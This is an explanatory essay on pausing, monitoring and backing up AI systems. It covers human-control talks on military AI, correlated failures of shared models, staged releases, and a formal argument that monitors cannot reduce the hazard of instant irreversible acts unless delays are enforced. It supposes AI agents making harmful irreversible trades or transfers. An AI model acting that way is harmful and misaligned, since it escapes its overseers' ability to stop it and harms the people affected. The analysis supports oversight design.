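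Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details, and China said in its account that AI should always remain under human control (Catherine Thorbecke, *The AI arms race has a new front*, 2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had agreed that people must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. No written statement released after the talks included this agreement, according to Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026).

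Unlike an automatic pause, a rule that people must be involved requires their approval beforehand. If both sides kept to it, an accidental first shot would be less likely. But "involved" could describe an officer who studies each target for ten minutes or one who approves a new target every two seconds, and the other side can't easily check which.

The two governments could start with a narrower rule that is easier to observe. They might agree, for example, that after any unexpected shot, unmanned ships on both sides would stop firing and turn away from each other for 15 minutes, a turn both sides could see. The rule would have to work despite cheating and faulty sensors, and neither navy would learn much about how well it did until an incident occurred.

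### One fault behind many services

Suppose hospitals, banks and power companies all build their systems on the same AI model, and an update introduces a serious fault. Nobody is attacking these systems, and the developer can withdraw the update, but many services fail at once.

Nagaraj and Lee show that adding more users of a shared model does not reduce this risk. Imagine 1,000 clinics, each with its own software that fails on 1 percent of days. On a typical day, about ten clinics have a failure, and the other 990 can take their patients. If all the clinics use one model that fails on 1 percent of days, the average is still ten failures a day, but every clinic fails at once on about one day in 100 and none fail on the other days.

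On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to computers that ran its software. It withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but about 8.5 million Windows computers had already crashed, according to Microsoft's estimate. Withdrawing the update prevented further crashes but did not repair these computers, and staff had to fix many of them by hand.

A staged release would have limited the damage. If CrowdStrike had first sent the update to 1 percent of those computers and waited two hours, about 85,000 would have crashed. An automatic pause could have blocked the rest of the release as soon as they stopped responding. Staged releases work best for faults that show up quickly. A model that gave slightly wrong drug doses might pass a two-hour test and then harm patients for weeks.

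If the faulty model is already in use everywhere, the developer has to choose what replaces it. Switching it off could leave hospitals with nothing in its place. Going back to the previous version is often better, if the developer has kept it ready and it doesn't have the same fault.

For older faults, services need a different model as a backup, one that is unlikely to fail for the same reasons as the main model. Suppose each model fails on 1 percent of days. If their faults are independent, both fail on one day in 10,000. But if half of each model's faults come from a shared source, such as the same training data or cloud provider, both fail on about one day in 200.

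The backup also needs enough capacity. If it can carry only a fifth of the normal traffic, someone has to decide beforehand which users get priority, such as an intensive care unit over an online shop. Otherwise the switch could overload the backup and make it fail too.

### Harm that happens before a monitor can act

Each of these crises leaves at least a little time between the first sign of trouble and the worst harm, but some harmful acts leave none. Once a trade has gone through or a bank transfer has left the account, a monitor can only report it.

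Nagaraj and Lee prove that, under one important assumption, monitoring cannot lower the risk of an irreversible event of this kind. In their model, such events occur at random at a constant rate, or hazard, Λ. The probability of at least one event in *T* years is:

1 − e^(−Λ*T*)

A monitor detects the event only when it happens, and nothing the monitor does beforehand changes Λ. The formula therefore gives the same answer regardless of the number of monitors, their speed, or the threshold the operator sets.

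Suppose the hazard is 2 percent a year. Over ten years Λ*T* is 0.2, so the chance of a catastrophe is about 18 percent, with or without a circuit breaker. If the operator halves the hazard to 1 percent before switching the system on, the ten-year chance falls to about 9.5 percent. The operator might do this by taking away an agent's password for the live database or by putting a hard limit on the size of its trades.

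#### The assumption behind the result

Nagaraj and Lee assume that the irreversible act takes no time and that its hazard depends only on which actions are available to the agent, so monitors and interventions do not affect the hazard while the system is running. They call this assumption "commit exogeneity".

The proof follows easily from this assumption, so the main question is how often the assumption is true. It seems too strong wherever there are warning signs. For example, a pause triggered by an agent's earlier odd behaviour would prevent any bank transfer the agent was about to make.

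Suppose half of the 2 percent hazard comes from periods when the agent is already behaving strangely, and a breaker stops the agent in time to remove half of that part. The hazard then falls to 1.5 percent, and the ten-year chance of a catastrophe falls to about 14 percent. Removing half of the dangerous actions would have reduced the risk more. If the agent behaves normally until it takes a dangerous action, the breaker makes no difference and Nagaraj and Lee's result still holds.

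#### Making an action slow enough to catch

An operator can also build a delay into the action, such as the one-hour hold on payments to new accounts described earlier. That hold would give the finance office more than the 31 minutes it needed to stop the forger's payments.

Nagaraj and Lee accept this reply. They write that people can partly control an act that takes time to become final, and that control improves the further the delay exceeds the time needed to detect and react. They count an enforced delay as prevention, because someone has to build it into the system beforehand. But the delay helps only if someone checks the payment during the hour, so monitoring, which could do nothing against an instant payment, becomes valuable.

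Suppose an operator delays the actions that account for half of the 2 percent hazard, and monitors catch four in five of the bad ones in time. The remaining hazard is 1.2 percent, with 1 percent from instant actions and 0.2 percent from delayed actions that monitors miss. The ten-year chance is then about 11 percent, slightly more than the 9.5 percent if the operator removed the delayed actions altogether, but the agent can still use them for legitimate work.

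Some automated systems cannot do their job if they have to pause for a human decision. A missile defence that waited an hour before firing would be worthless, and a power grid sometimes has to disconnect a line within a fraction of a second. Designers of these systems have to limit what the machine can do or accept the remaining risk.

### When a pause takes away help

A pause may also remove AI systems that were helping. In a falling market, it could stop agents that were about to buy. In a hospital, it could take away a tool that staff use to decide which patients to treat first. People lose more from switching off AI systems as those systems become more capable.

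Danielsson gives a reason to think the loss may be smaller than it seems. AI systems learn from data, and there is little data about severe financial crises because they are rare and each is different. Danielsson calls this "wrong way risk", meaning that AI has the least relevant data to learn from for the situations where people need it most. The argument is weaker for emergencies that resemble common events. A model trained on thousands of computer intrusions may still be very useful during the next one, as Hugging Face's own agents were in July.

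Dependence on an automated system also makes pausing it harder to justify. In the earlier example, a false trip cost the company $2,000 and a missed fault cost $150,000, so it made sense to pause the payment agent if the chance of a real fault was above 1.3 percent. Suppose the company has since let go of everyone who could pay bills by hand, and a false trip now costs $50,000. Pausing then makes sense only if the chance is above 25 percent, so the same circuit breaker is less useful.

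It can reverse some of this by keeping a few people in practice. Gruetzemacher similarly argues that governments that have prepared their food, medicine and power supplies for a shutdown will be more willing to order one when they need to.

The company could also stop the agent from acting but let it keep giving advice. Without access to the bank account, the agent could still review the day's payments and point out unusual ones. But if the agent itself is at fault, its advice may be wrong too, so a different model should check the records, preferably one from another developer. A hospital could do the same by taking away a faulty system's power to order drugs while doctors continue to see its suggestions next to those of a second system. This costs more than an off switch, and doctors would need practice working with two systems that disagree.
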